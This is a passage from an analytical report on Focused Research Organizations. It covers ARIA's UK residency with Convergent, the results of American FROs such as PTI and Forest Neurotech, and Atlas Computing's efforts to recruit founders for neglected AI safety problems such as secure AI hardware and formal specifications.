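ARIA doesn't seem to have explained why Echo received less than Meridial. Echo might need less money at first, because it relies partly on software and existing data while Meridial has to build complicated instruments. Or ARIA may have wanted to support two teams but been unable to afford £14 million for each. The combined £21 million is close to the minimum for two projects of the suggested size. If Echo needs at least £10 million, Wasik will have to raise another £3 million while running a new organization. Her fundraising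 record would be especially useful then, and may have made ARIA more comfortable with a smaller award.

### How long it took

Convergent's plan for 2025 and the later announcements give this timetable:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 9, 2024 | ARIA announces its partnership with Convergent |
| January 31, 2025 | Webinar for applicants |
| April 2025 | Online interviews |
| May 15, 2025 | Finalist day |
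| Mid-June to December 2025 | Residency, ending with the pitch day |
| By February 17, 2026 | ARIA has chosen two teams |
| March 31, 2026 | Launch event in London |
| April 21, 2026 | Formal announcement of Meridial and Echo Labs |

The formal announcement came just under 15 months after the webinar and about 18 months after the partnership. The residency took six of those months. Convergent had asked founders to be ready to launch in the second quarter of 2026, and both teams met that deadline.

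The Lean FRO took longer to set up, almost two years from first contact, although it was not obviously harder to prepare. Having a funder in place and a fixed decision date probably saved time in Britain, but two cases are too few to be confident.

Time to launch also covers only an early stage of an organization's development. On April 9, Meridial had a leader and money but was still advertising for an engineer to help build its main instrument, a microscope (Meridial, *Engineer/Sr Engineer, Optics and Photonics*, 2026).

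### The three teams that ARIA did not fund

ARIA did not fund the teams working on corals, environmental data or AI hardware. Neither ARIA nor Convergent appears to have said why, or what the founders did next. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Activation Partners* still credited Convergent with only two British FROs.

These teams may best show whether the residency helps people who don't win. Each should have finished with a detailed plan, comments from experts and a list of possible users. Convergent had also promised a panel of funders at the final pitch, so another donor could have funded one of the projects. If none did, each founder had spent about 500 hours on an organization that would not exist, though some of that work could still be useful for a grant application or a smaller project.

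The environmental data team, at least, could also have formed a start-up, since its software might have paying customers. ARIA also supports 5050 UK, a programme in which the investment firm Fifty Years helps scientists start companies. In its first 15 months, 86 people took part and founded 26 companies, which together raised more than £7.5 million. Shah describes one participant who arrived convinced that investors would never support the idea and has since raised over £1 million. This matters when choosing FRO projects, because a founder can be wrong that no investor would pay for the work.

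### How much difference the training made

Convergent wanted at least one new FRO and got two. That is a success for the partnership, but it is weak evidence that the training helped. ARIA had planned to fund one or two teams, so two launches would have been likely even if the residency had taught the founders nothing, provided that at least two of the five were reasonably good when they arrived.

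There was no comparison group of similar teams that didn't receive the training, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of selection. Wasik had already founded two companies, and she might have produced an equally good proposal if ARIA had only given her six months and a deadline. Fisek's case could be more informative, because his biography describes a career in research and he probably had more to learn about running an organization. But one founder is little evidence, and nobody seems to have published the proposals from before and after the residency.

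The teams that narrowly missed a place would make a fairly good comparison group. Convergent could ask them a year later whether they had developed their plans, found money or given up. If most had given up, this would suggest the residency kept good ideas alive. If several had started organizations anyway, the residency's main contribution might have been to identify capable people and introduce them to a funder. That would still be useful, but Convergent could do it more cheaply than with a six-month course.

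Even so, the training could be worthwhile without making a large difference. If each team had two or three participants, the payments to founders came to £200,000–300,000, or about 1–1.5% of the £21 million that ARIA awarded. Staff, travel and events would have added to the cost. A programme at this price could pay for itself by preventing one serious mistake in an FRO's budget, or by showing ARIA that a team it liked in May was not ready to run an FRO.

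Most of the evidence that the residency worked well comes from the two organizations that ran it. Shah's review praises all of ARIA's partners and quotes several of them praising ARIA. What Meridial and Echo build will be more important evidence. Neither seems to have announced a major result in the eight months since their launch, which is normal for organizations expected to need several years.

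### Plans for a second residency

Convergent planned to run "Version 2 of the Residency" in 2026, according to *Partner, UK Partnerships & Programmes*, its job advertisement for someone to lead its British work. The new partner would look for ideas in British universities, recruit founding teams, and sit on the boards of British FROs. This suggests that Convergent wanted to search more actively the second time instead of relying mainly on an open call.

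The advertisement also mentions launching FROs with ARIA "and other funders". A second funder could help the teams considerably, because in the first residency a founder who failed to persuade ARIA had no other obvious source of money. It could also open the programme to subjects outside ARIA's opportunity spaces.

As of early December 2026, however, Convergent does not seem to have announced a call for applications or the names of a second group. ARIA still says that Convergent runs the residency, but gives no dates. The original partnership was for three years from October 2024, so there is time for another round.

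## How the chosen leaders have fared

Convergent's earliest leaders have had four or five years to produce results, some of which are in papers that other scientists can check.

### What the leaders found difficult

Marblestone and Gamick report that some founders struggled to make important decisions quickly, to release work before it felt perfect, or to manage a team that kept growing and changing. They don't say how many founders had these problems.

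All three difficulties make sense for people who come from research. A professor who can't choose between two designs for an instrument can ask a student to test both for another year. At an FRO that spends $30 million over five years, each month costs about $500,000, and many of the staff may be waiting for the decision. Scientists also learn to hold back a result until reviewers can find little wrong with it. But someone who builds a tool needs to know early whether other people can use it, and often the only way to find out is to give them a version that still has faults.

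University labs tend to add a student or two a year, but the Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) grew from three founders to 22 staff in two years. At that speed, a founder has to hire people whose skills they can't easily judge, and a job that an early employee did well may not exist a year later.

Convergent now recommends that FRO leaders have executive coaches. A coach can ask a chief executive why a decision has taken six weeks, or help them prepare to fire someone. A leader may also find it easier to admit a mistake to a coach than to Convergent, whose people sit on the FRO's board.

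Convergent also advises founders to bring in operational and technical leads from industry early on. Someone who has run an engineering team at an instrument company knows how to plan around a part that takes four months to arrive and how to tell when a prototype is good enough to send out. Having these leads make some of the decisions may work better than trying to teach the founder to make all of them. Convergent also arranges mentoring between FRO leaders, and in the UK residency it tried preparing several teams together.

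If none of this is enough, Convergent can use its board seats to guide a change of plan or a reorganization of the executive team. Marblestone and Gamick say optimism and commitment to the mission help FROs through such changes, but they don't give an example. So when an FRO gets a new chief executive, outsiders may not know whether the board wanted the change.

Convergent learned much of this after it had chosen most of its American leaders, so their record is better evidence about whom it picked and how it helped them on the job than about the training it offers now.

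### How Convergent changed its milestones

In many early proposals, Convergent modelled its milestones on those of DARPA, which sets specific numerical goals, including intermediate ones, in its contracts. This seemed to suit an organization with a precise aim and a fixed end date. But Marblestone and Gamick found that teams could rarely predict the right intermediate goals years ahead, because they learned most from trying things that failed.

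A reasonable target could have misdirected PTI's work. If a donor in 2023 had required 27 chemical barcodes by 2025, PTI would have missed the target badly, with only nine, even though it could analyse 27 samples together by staggering them in three batches. The target would also have given the team a reason to keep making barcodes after it had found a quicker way to analyse that many samples together.

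The usual measures for start-ups, such as users, revenue and money raised, didn't fit either. A team developing a new way to map brains may have no users for years, even if the work is going well.

Convergent now advises leaders to combine several kinds of milestone. In the table below, the first and last examples come from Marblestone and Gamick, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Kind of milestone | Purpose | Example |
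|---|---|---|
| Long-term aim, or "North Star" | Keeps the team working toward one result | Make it a hundred times cheaper to map brain wiring |
| Go/no-go point | Tests whether the basic idea works, and may justify stopping | Stop if the method can't follow a nerve cell through a small sample |
| Intermediate goal | Builds confidence or prompts a change of approach | Map one small region at a tenth of the present cost |
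| Quarterly task | Tells staff what to do next | Rerun sample set 57 |

The team revises its near-term goals several times a year but keeps its long-term aim. Leaders still have to explain these changes to funders, who may have different priorities. This is harder when an FRO is developing both software and laboratory equipment, since one may be ahead of schedule while the other is behind.

Flexible goals make it harder to hold a leader to account, because a leader who can change a target can also change it to hide a failure. The board and the fixed term are both safeguards, and Marblestone told the Hertz Foundation that the fixed term keeps an organization focused and accountable. A go/no-go point helps only if someone is willing to stop the project, and Convergent does not seem to have described an FRO that stopped at one.

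Convergent also learned that a working prototype isn't enough, so it now has each FRO recruit an "impact committee" of people who can help get the technology into use, alongside its scientific advisers. Marblestone and Gamick don't expect mainstream adoption within an FRO's lifetime, but they want each FRO to at least point toward a new way of doing experiments or developing technology. By that standard, the leaders' results so far are promising but mostly incomplete.

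### Protein analysis at PTI

PTI has published the most detailed figures. Its scientists study proteins with mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by measuring the masses of their fragments. These machines normally handle one sample at a time, so comparing thousands of cells or patients is slow.

Specht, Yeh and colleagues screened 576 compounds for ones that make protein fragments easier to detect (*PSMtags improve peptide sequencing and throughput in sensitive proteomics*, 2025). They made nine versions of the best compound that differ only in mass, so a mass spectrometer can identify which sample a fragment came from. With nine samples in each run, the team could analyse 240 samples a day. It collected 28,359 protein measurements in the time the standard method, without labels, took to collect 4,340.

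The method of staggering batches comes from a companion paper, *Increasing mass spectrometry throughput using time-encoded sample multiplexing* (Derks, McDonnell and colleagues, 2025). With three batches of nine, the team could analyse more than 500 samples a day, and expects to pass 1,000 eventually. Overlapping so many samples makes their signals hard to tell apart, so PTI also wrote open-source software to separate them.

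Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that FROs had already improved the "cost-performance" of protein analysis 27-fold. That is probably too generous. Twenty-seven is the number of samples in a run, and Slavov's university lab could run three together before PTI existed, so the gain over the lab's earlier method was ninefold. Output also grows more slowly than the number of samples in a run. Going from nine samples to 27 only about doubled the number analysed per day, and running nine together produced about 6.5 times as many measurements as the standard method. These figures also measure speed, while the cost per sample depends on labour and chemicals too.

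Even so, the ninefold gain nearly matches Slavov's two-year prediction, though it is far short of his five-year prediction of up to a thousandfold. In an October 2025 design study, Specht and two colleagues calculated that barcodes about the size of existing commercial ones could distinguish hundreds of samples, but these barcodes do not exist yet.

PTI has since worked on getting more information from each sample as well as running more samples. In October 2026 it published a method that identifies about 270,000 distinct protein fragments per sample, more than twice as many as comparable simple methods. The team used it on brain samples from people with Parkinson's disease and found protein changes that the usual approach had missed. As of that month, PTI was still a nonprofit FRO and hiring.

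#### A university lab with a similar idea

Two months after PTI released its staggered method, a group led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a related one, *SynchroSep-MS* (Lancaster, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The group fed two samples into one machine through separate columns, a few minutes apart. They detected about 16,700 groups of proteins across the two samples, nearly twice as many as from a single sample.

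So a university lab and its collaborators could develop the basic idea without an FRO. PTI went further by running three batches and combining them with its barcodes. But the Wisconsin group was trying to show that its approach worked, not to analyse as many samples as possible, so comparing 27 samples with two isn't a fair way to judge the institutions. The comparison does suggest that an FRO may help most when a result needs several kinds of specialist, since PTI's 27-sample result needed chemists to make the barcodes, other staff to stagger the samples and programmers to separate the signals.

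### Brain maps, ocean carbon and other results

E11 Bio aims to cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold. In 2025 it introduced a technology called PRISM, which Norman (2025), then head of Forest Neurotech, publicized as work by a "sister FRO". PRISM uses simple light microscopes. Researchers have usually needed electron microscopes to trace the finest connections between nerve cells, but electron microscopes are expensive and slow for anything as large as a brain.

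This is progress on one of the main obstacles, but E11 has not yet mapped a whole mouse brain at the target price. In December 2025, Marblestone said only that new FRO methods "could help" make maps of entire mammalian brains affordable.

[C]Worthy has already released a global atlas of how well ocean alkalinity enhancement would work. In this technique, a company adds alkaline material to seawater so that the water absorbs more carbon dioxide from the air. The benefit depends on place and season, because the treated water may sink before it has absorbed much. A company could use the atlas to choose a site, and a buyer of carbon credits could use it to check the company's claims. The atlas is a good example of a public good, but its value depends on whether buyers and regulators come to rely on it, and there is little public evidence yet that they do.

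Other leaders have also produced tools or data. EvE Bio has released what Marblestone calls the largest map of which drugs act on which targets. He also cites automated labs that test ways to get DNA into unfamiliar microbes, which is Cultivarium's field.

These results show that the leaders could build a team and get it to produce something, which was not obvious in 2021. They are weaker evidence of whether the FROs changed their fields. To find out, someone would have to count how many outside labs use PTI's barcodes or EvE's data, and ask those labs what they can now do that they couldn't before.

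### Forest Neurotech and Merge Labs

Forest Neurotech has had the most eventful history of the ten. It launched in October 2023 with $14 million in donations, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Sumner Norman was chief executive, Tyson Aflalo chief science officer and Will Biederman chief technology officer. Forest also signed a five-year development agreement with Butterfly Network, which supplied its ultrasound chips.

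Forest Neurotech wanted to observe and influence activity across the whole brain without inserting electrodes. It uses ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres deep, whereas electrodes detect only nearby cells and the most invasive implants reach a few millimetres. Its main product, Forest 1, is a research scanner smaller than a car key fob, which Forest says can image and stimulate deep parts of the human brain. Forest also became a partner in a British project on ultrasound brain interfaces, led from a hospital trust. ARIA is funding the project with £6.5 million from 2025 to 2028, according to the University of Plymouth.

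#### Two founders start a company

While running Forest, Norman began thinking about a start-up to bring the technology to more people. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* reports that its author put Norman in touch with Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, around September 2024, less than a year after Forest's launch. In January 2026, Merge Labs, whose six co-founders included Norman and Aflalo, announced that it had raised $252 million, 18 times Forest's launch funding.

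WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman's New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* describes Merge as a spin-off from Forest and says Forest would continue as a nonprofit. In September 2026, Forest changed its name to Arbor Neuroscience and Philip Sabes became chief executive, according to the trade news site Inside BCI's *Arbor Neuroscience CEO Philip Sabes tells Shanghai BCI symposium that prediction is the neuromodulation bottleneck* (2026). It is unclear exactly when Norman gave up the job.

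Convergent can fairly count Merge as a success, because it wants FROs to pass their technology on. With $252 million, Merge can attempt things that Forest could not, and two of the people who know the technology best are there to help. Investors' interest also suggests that Convergent had backed capable founders.

Donors had paid for a public good and had probably expected Forest's leaders to stay. Norman and Aflalo started Merge when more than half of the Butterfly agreement's term remained, and the British project had named both of them as partners until 2028. In a 2024 press release on Business Wire, Forest promised to share its tools and discoveries with other scientists, but Merge's investors have no obvious reason to want Merge to do the same.

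It is also hard to tell how much of Merge came out of Forest. Merge plans to combine ultrasound with proteins that make nerve cell activity easier to detect. Core Memory reports that much of Merge's early technology came from the Caltech lab of Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder. Some version of Merge might have existed without Forest.

#### The new chief executive

Sabes was a founding scientist at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, and worked there from 2017 to 2020. He later co-founded another neurotechnology company, which reportedly failed to raise enough money. He wasn't one of Forest's founders, so he is the clearest known case of someone taking over an American FRO that other people had designed.

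Sabes seems to have brought his own view of the problem. Forest's stated goal was a device that could sense and influence the whole brain. Sabes argues that the main bottleneck is prediction, because doctors can't reliably tell how a patient will respond to brain stimulation. Forest's scanner could still help by collecting the data needed for such predictions. If Arbor does well, it may be because Sabes ran Forest's plan well or because he changed it.

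Arbor also promoted Whitney Griggs to its leadership. Griggs is probably the Caltech researcher whose doctoral work on ultrasound interfaces Norman had praised a year earlier. If so, the organization replaced its founder with an outsider but kept someone senior who knew the original science.

### Other departures and endings

EvE Bio, where Houskeeper seems to have taken over from Busa, is the only other American FRO whose chief executive appears to have changed. Two changes among ten organizations in about five years isn't obviously a lot, especially since one of them looks like two colleagues moving into the jobs that suited them.

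None of the ten seems to have closed. Marblestone said in December 2025 that a small number had become new nonprofits, but he did not name them. In April 2026 Convergent Research still listed all ten as FROs, without marking which had become independent.

Some reasons for turning an FRO into a permanent nonprofit are better than others. Lean FRO has a sensible one: it plans to become a foundation because mathematicians will need somebody to maintain the software. Another FRO might continue mainly because its staff want to keep their jobs, which a fixed term is meant to prevent. As the oldest FROs reach five years in 2026 and 2027, their donors will have to decide which reason applies to each.

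The absence of closures could also be a bad sign. Marblestone says FROs are what people usually call "high risk, high reward" projects, although he dislikes the phrase. If ten supposedly risky projects all survive, Convergent may have chosen unusually well, but it may also have backed safe projects or been slow to end weak ones. Future leaders would learn more from a published account of one failed FRO than from another list of successes.

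### What critics say

Convergent's results come from a small number of projects that it chose carefully and supported closely, so they don't really resolve Pierre Azoulay's doubt that governments should expand independent labs. A government that funded many more projects might have to accept less talented leaders or less suitable problems.

Daniel Correa of the Federation of American Scientists says that FROs fill one kind of gap but are not better than universities or companies in general. That claim is fair, but it doesn't establish that FROs fill the gap well.

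Outsiders also have less evidence to judge by than they would with ordinary academic research. Marblestone says journals are too slow for an FRO in the middle of its work, so the teams often release preprints, which are papers published before journal review. Other labs then get the methods sooner and can test them directly. But other labs are unlikely to repeat something as large as EvE's drug map, and Convergent's reviewers do not publish their assessments.

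The federation has advertised a public "FRO-casting" challenge for scientists and forecasters. If participants predicted what particular FROs would achieve, comparing those predictions with the results would give Convergent's supporters a standard they had not set themselves.

### The leader, the problem or the money

An FRO may do well because Convergent found the right leader, because it found the right problem, or because the team had far more money than other scientists in its field. An organization that wants to copy Convergent needs to know which of these mattered, because finding leaders, finding problems and raising money are different jobs.

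PTI comes closest to a before-and-after comparison with the same leader. Slavov led the work both at his university and at the FRO, and the number of samples per run rose from three to 27 after he moved to the larger organization, so his ability can't explain the whole change. Some progress would have come with time anyway, as the Wisconsin paper suggests, but screening 576 compounds takes many people and a lot of money. Convergent Research lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt and the investor Ken Griffin as PTI's supporters. If they had given the same amount to Slavov's university lab, he might have hired the same chemists, but he might have found it harder to pay and manage them as one team.

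Lean FRO's success is probably due more to the problem it works on than to its leader, since Lean already had many users before AI developers needed it too. A less gifted leader might still have done quite well with that much demand, although de Moura had created the demand by inventing Lean. Most of Convergent's founders likewise invented their organization's central method, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the leader from that of the problem.

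Money explains less of what happened at Forest, which launched with $14 million, below the usual range for an FRO. Access to Butterfly's chips let Forest do more with that money. Investors put $252 million into Merge partly because of Norman and Aflalo, which is some evidence that the founders were unusually good. It is weaker evidence that they were good at running an FRO, because investors care more about what a team might build next.

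Changes of leader could help separate these explanations. If Arbor produces good tools under Sabes, that would suggest a capable manager can take over a well-chosen problem from its inventors. If it struggles, the founders may have been essential, but Arbor might also be short of money or have picked the wrong new direction. One case won't settle the question, so Convergent would need to record the budget and goals before and after each change of chief executive at an FRO.

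## Atlas Computing and other attempts to create leaders for AI safety projects

Most of Convergent's FROs began with a scientist who had already developed a method. Atlas Computing, a small US nonprofit, instead starts by picking a risk from AI that nobody seems to be dealing with. Its staff work out what might reduce the risk, then look for an experienced specialist to lead the work. Evan Miyazono, who founded and runs Atlas, is also a research fellow at Convergent.

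Convergent has had a part in two other attempts to start AI safety projects. One of the five teams in its UK residency worked on hardware for trustworthy AI, and Miyazono is designing an FRO for tools that help people state exactly what software must do. As of early December 2026, neither project seems to have become an FRO, and Atlas does not appear to have named any founders.

### From prototypes to "owners"

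Miyazono had already built the research arm of the technology company Protocol Labs and run a venture studio there that launched three companies and two nonprofits, according to Convergent Research's *Evan Miyazono*.

Miyazono formed Atlas Computing in October 2023, at first to build software. When it introduced itself publicly in April 2024, it had two staff and had raised almost $1 million, mostly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on AI risk. In his newsletter, *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) argued that developers could give AI systems measurable safety guarantees in limited areas, as other engineers do for their products. Atlas planned to build prototypes to show this and to gather researchers around Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme with similar aims.

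By March 2025, Atlas had a grant to prototype tools for writing specifications. It was also turning its work on secure hardware for AI chips into a separate company, Earendil, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Miyazono, 2025, *Atlas Computing updates*).

That August, Atlas Computing announced a new strategy. It would list the most important neglected problems related to powerful AI, with possible solutions and the skills each one needed, and help a few specialists start work on them. The result could be a start-up, a nonprofit, a think tank or a project inside an AI company, whereas Convergent mostly creates FROs. In the same update, Miyazono announced his fellowship at Convergent. He had concluded that his specification and hardware projects both made more sense at the scale of an FRO, so he would do much of that work at Convergent. Atlas needed a new focus because those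 projects had been a large part of its work.

Atlas published its list that autumn. By February 2026 it had a broad list of challenges and another of about 20 in cybersecurity. According to *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2026), many grantmakers complain that too few organizations have the right knowledge, skills and contacts to solve the most important problems. Atlas would therefore design the solution first and then recruit people, whom it calls "owners", to carry it out.

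*Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, the text of Atlas Computing's home page, argues that closing a gap may take more skills than any one person has, but that a project needs many of them only at the start. A security engineer, for example, might have to find a first donor and map out who has a stake in the problem, and then never do either again. Atlas would do this work and leave the engineer to run the project. That seems right for some tasks, but fundraising is a poor example because Convergent's FROs have found it especially hard to raise money in the middle of a project, when Atlas would already have handed over.

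#### Becoming an incubator

Atlas Computing used to say that it was not an incubator, meaning an organization that takes in founders and helps them develop their ideas. In an early version of its job advertisement *Field Strategist*, Atlas said it was trying to be neither an incubator nor a think tank. On its home page, it also said it was not a venture studio or a fellowship, and offered to direct people with good ideas to a more suitable institution. In a later version of the advertisement, it said it wanted to fill the gap between think tanks and incubators. In 2026, it opened a programme for founders, which it called "the incubator", and gave the job the title "Incubated Founder".

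The change is smaller than it sounds, because Atlas still chooses the subject. It warns applicants who already have a solution and mainly want funding that the programme is probably not for them. But the founder now designs the project, whereas Atlas had planned to design it and then find someone to take it over.

Atlas doesn't seem to have explained why it added this second route. One likely advantage is that a specialist may be more willing to leave a good job for a plan they have shaped themselves. The new route also avoids a handover, which is probably the riskiest step in Atlas's original method. Convergent offers no well-documented precedent for such a handover.

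### Atlas's legal relation to Convergent

Atlas is more likely a separate nonprofit than a subsidiary of Convergent, although the job site Jobgether lists Atlas's 2026 vacancies under Convergent's name. In August 2025 Miyazono announced that the US tax authorities had recognized Atlas as a charity, and said "we're our own nonprofit now". On his personal website, he describes leading Atlas and being a fellow at Convergent as separate roles.

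The job listings don't settle the matter, because Convergent's recruitment page also lists jobs at organizations it supports. In April 2026, for example, Jobera's *Convergentresearch* (2026) included several jobs at E11 Bio. Convergent may handle some of Atlas's recruitment, as it handles some human resources work for its FROs, but neither organization seems to have described such an arrangement. They also don't appear to have announced a merger since August 2025.

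This affects who can step in when something goes wrong. There is no public sign that Convergent has the same power over Atlas as it has over its FROs, or that it would have that power over the organizations Atlas creates.

### Field strategists and founders

Atlas is recruiting for two roles. A field strategist prepares projects for other people to lead, and a founder prepares one project and then leads it.

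| | Field strategist | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | One or two at a time for junior staff, three to five for senior staff | One |
| Time | An ongoing job, with about three to five months for each set of projects | Six months to two years, or less if the plan is ready sooner |
| Main result | Plans for new projects, and people to lead them | A founding team, and a proposal for a first grant of about $10 million |
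| Salary | $140,000 to about $200,000 a year | $150,000–250,000 a year, with more possible for senior people |
| Afterwards | Stays at Atlas | Leaves Atlas to run the project |

#### What a field strategist does

A fuller version of Atlas Computing's *Field Strategist* describes a plan to hire three to seven people for this role. Within six months, each should have written at least two plans and introduced one possible founder to funders. A plan has to explain how advances in AI create a particular risk and what could be done about it. It must also name likely funders, explain how they would decide, and describe the skills a founder would need and where to find such a person.

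Atlas also wants leading experts to say that the solution is plausible, and decision-makers to say that it is sufficient, meaning that they would change their behaviour because of it. Suppose a strategist is working on a way to prove that a data centre is only running AI models, not training new ones. Chip engineers could say whether such a proof is technically possible. But government officials would have to say whether they would trust it enough to base an agreement on it, and if they wouldn't, there would be little point in building it.

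Atlas made this test stricter as it developed the role. An early version of the advertisement required strategists to speak to a project's future users and get introductions to the best advisers, but neither group had to endorse the plan. Even so, an official can express support without committing to anything. The official may just be polite, or may have changed jobs by the time the project is finished. Asking officials what they would pay for, or what rule they would change, would probably be more informative.

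The workload for senior strategists looks very ambitious. Preparing three to five projects every three to five months means about 7 to 20 a year. Convergent has launched twelve FROs in about five years with a larger staff, although it also helps run them. If each of the strategist's projects needed the $10 million that Atlas has in mind for its founders, one person would be asking donors for $70–200 million a year. Most of the plans would presumably go unfunded or cost much less.

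#### What a founder does

A founder starts with a rough direction and must turn it into a specific project. According to Atlas Computing's *Incubated Founder*, the founder collects the same kinds of statement from experts and decision-makers, recruits a founding team and advisers, sets milestones, and finds users who will commit if certain conditions are met. Atlas introduces the founder to an interested donor, and the founder writes the grant proposal with that donor. Finally, the founder pitches to funders such as Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization that supports AI safety work.

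The target of about $10 million is roughly what Convergent asks of an anchor funder, and half the minimum cost of a typical FRO. Atlas doesn't guarantee that a founder will get this money. If nobody can agree on a project worth expanding, Atlas promises to help the founder find another job.

Atlas Computing offers founders a salary of at least $75,000 for six months while they plan. Participants in the UK residency could receive £20,000 for six months of part-time work. Atlas's salary makes it easier for someone with a mortgage to leave a job, which Atlas requires and the residency did not. At the advertised rates, two years of planning would cost Atlas $300,000–500,000 in salary for each founder, or 3–5% of a $10 million grant.

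Atlas would also be pleased if a founder became a grantmaker or a mentor to later founders. Founders and field strategists can switch roles too, so someone who finds they don't want to run an organization can still be useful. This flexibility is sensible, but it will make the programme hard to judge. If Atlas counts an adviser as a success, it could report good results without producing anyone to lead a project.

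### Who Atlas wants

The first group of founders will work on securing AI infrastructure. Atlas gives three main examples of problems that need an owner: preventing the theft of AI models and algorithms, preventing tampering with models, and letting outsiders verify what a data centre is doing. It plans for later groups to work on other subjects.

Field strategists have broader responsibilities. Atlas originally expected the first of them to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "epistemic security", which includes detecting faked media and protecting elections from disinformation. In the 2026 version, Atlas replaced biosecurity with data centre security.

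For both routes, Atlas wants the leaders to be career professionals who have spent a decade or more doing very similar work. It thinks most of these projects don't need the young, risk-seeking generalists whom venture capitalists like to back. Someone who has protected government networks for ten years already knows things a talented recent graduate would have to learn, such as how skilled attackers behave and which officials have to approve a new system.

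For founders, Atlas lists four kinds of background:

- cybersecurity for national security, especially in intelligence work, in testing systems by attacking them, or in building facilities meant to withstand the most capable governments
- research on the security of machine learning
- work at a leading AI company, or in security at a large cloud provider, hardware maker or government contractor
- exceptional ability in a related area, such as security standards or AI hardware

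Atlas counts experience leading an organization or managing people in an applicant's favour but doesn't require it. Convergent takes a similar view. However, it wanted applicants to its UK residency to already have at least the beginnings of a plan, while Atlas wants someone who can develop one.

Atlas says that very few people are qualified to solve these problems, and that most people working on catastrophic risks from AI lack the necessary security experience. So it probably has to recruit outside the AI safety community. But it also expects applicants to feel strongly compelled to do something about AI risk, which would exclude many good security engineers who have never thought much about the subject.

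Atlas also looks for people who would be able and inclined to do some of this work without its help. They are less likely to give up when Atlas stops supporting them. But if they would have started a similar project anyway, Atlas can take credit only for making it start sooner or go better.

### What Atlas has produced so far

Recruitment has taken longer than Atlas hoped. In November 2025, Miyazono expected a small group of new staff to start in December or January. In February 2026, he was still recruiting and raising money, and hoped the group would start later that quarter. He mentioned only field strategists in his February update, so Atlas probably added the founder programme later.

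As of early December 2026, Atlas doesn't appear to have named any founders or field strategists, or announced an organization that came from either route. It may have hired people without saying so, since someone leaving a sensitive security job might not want publicity. A founder who started in mid-2026 could also take until 2028 to finish a plan, so it's too early to count the lack of a launch as a failure.

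Two organizations did come out of Atlas's earlier work, Earendil and Theorem Labs. Earendil took over Atlas's hardware project, with Miyazono as a senior adviser. Atlas had also hired a researcher, Jason Gross, for ten months to work on its specification grant. His experiments suggested that existing AI systems were good enough to make real progress on the problem, and he then left to start Theorem Labs.

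In both cases Atlas staff were already doing the technical work before a separate organization existed, which is close to how Convergent found most of its American leaders. Neither case tests Atlas's newer idea that it can recruit an outsider to work on a problem from a list. But they suggest that paying a specialist to work on a problem for a few months can produce a founder, even if nobody has advertised for one.

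### The residency team working on AI hardware

Only one team in the UK residency had an obvious AI safety project. It pitched "Hardware for trustworthy AI", which ARIA did not fund. Convergent Research did not name the team's members in its programme for the pitch day, nor did ARIA in its later account of the two winners. The team doesn't seem to have announced an FRO or another funder since.

Convergent has published only the project's title, so it is unclear exactly what the team wanted to build. It was most likely hardware that lets an outsider check how someone is using AI chips without seeing their data. In August 2025, during the residency, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a publicly backed project of this kind in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, suggesting either an FRO or a programme like DARPA's. They argued that such checks would make it easier to trust AI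 systems and to show that they comply with rules, while protecting privacy and intellectual property.

Dalrymple created ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, so someone with influence at ARIA thought an FRO could suit this problem. But the proposal was for US policymakers, and no public evidence connects Dalrymple to the residency team. ARIA had planned to fund only one or two teams, so its choice doesn't show that it thought badly of the idea.

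Enough people seem to want to work on this problem. Atlas created Earendil to develop secure hardware, a team spent six months preparing a proposal in Britain, and Atlas now wants a founder to work on verifying what data centres do. Miyazono also thought in 2025 that his own hardware work would suit an FRO. The residency team lacked a donor at the end, but it's hard to tell, without knowing why ARIA turned the team down, whether better leadership would have helped.

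### The planned FRO for formal specifications

A formal specification is an exact statement, in a language a computer can check, of what a program must do. Proof assistants such as Lean can verify that a program meets its specification, but they can't check whether the specification matches what people wanted. For example, an engineer might specify only that a sorting program must return a list in the right order. A program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The engineer also has to specify that the output contains every item from the input.

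Miyazono is working with Convergent to design an FRO that would build tools for writing specifications and checking that they capture what people meant. Atlas presents this as a safer way to use AI in cybersecurity. A common proposal is to have one AI system find weaknesses in software and another fix them, but the first system would be a powerful weapon if an attacker obtained it. Atlas argues that engineers could instead use formal verification to prove that new software had no bugs, without ever finding the bugs in the old software. This is slightly overstated, because a proof would rule out only the bugs that the specification covers, which is also why good tools for writing specifications would be valuable.

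#### From a grant to a planned organization

The project began as a prototype at Atlas. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* describes an award for Miyazono and Daniel Windham, Atlas's software lead, to develop an AI tool that generates, reviews and validates specifications for computer code. This is probably the grant Miyazono reported in March 2025. Atlas meant to start with cryptography, where written descriptions are often precise, and hoped to later try the same approach on other kinds of policy.

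Miyazono has since brought together people who might use or build such tools. In 2025, Atlas organized a conference on AI and formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software is correct. In its survey, 70% of respondents said they would attend another and recommend it to colleagues. Atlas researcher Alexandre Rademaker is technical lead of CSLib, a project to express the ideas of an undergraduate computer science course in Lean. In May 2026, Apart Research and Atlas Computing published *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, a call for applicants to a part-time fellowship. Fellows work in small teams on specification, validation and security, and a mentor leads each project.

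These activities could help Miyazono find staff and advisers, much as a roadmapping workshop does for Convergent. The fellowship gives people practice at research but less practice at running projects, because mentors lead them.

The FRO is still a plan. Convergent has not listed it among the organizations it has launched, and neither Convergent nor Atlas seems to have published a budget, milestones or a proposed chief executive for it. Miyazono has said he is designing it, but he may not lead it, since he already runs Atlas and an FRO needs a full-time leader. Gross had done the relevant experiments and might have been a natural candidate, but he now has his own organization.

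Miyazono had decided by August 2025 that the work suited an FRO, so it has been in preparation for at least 16 months. The Lean FRO took almost two years to prepare, even though it already had users and leaders.

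## Which parts of the process carry over to AI safety

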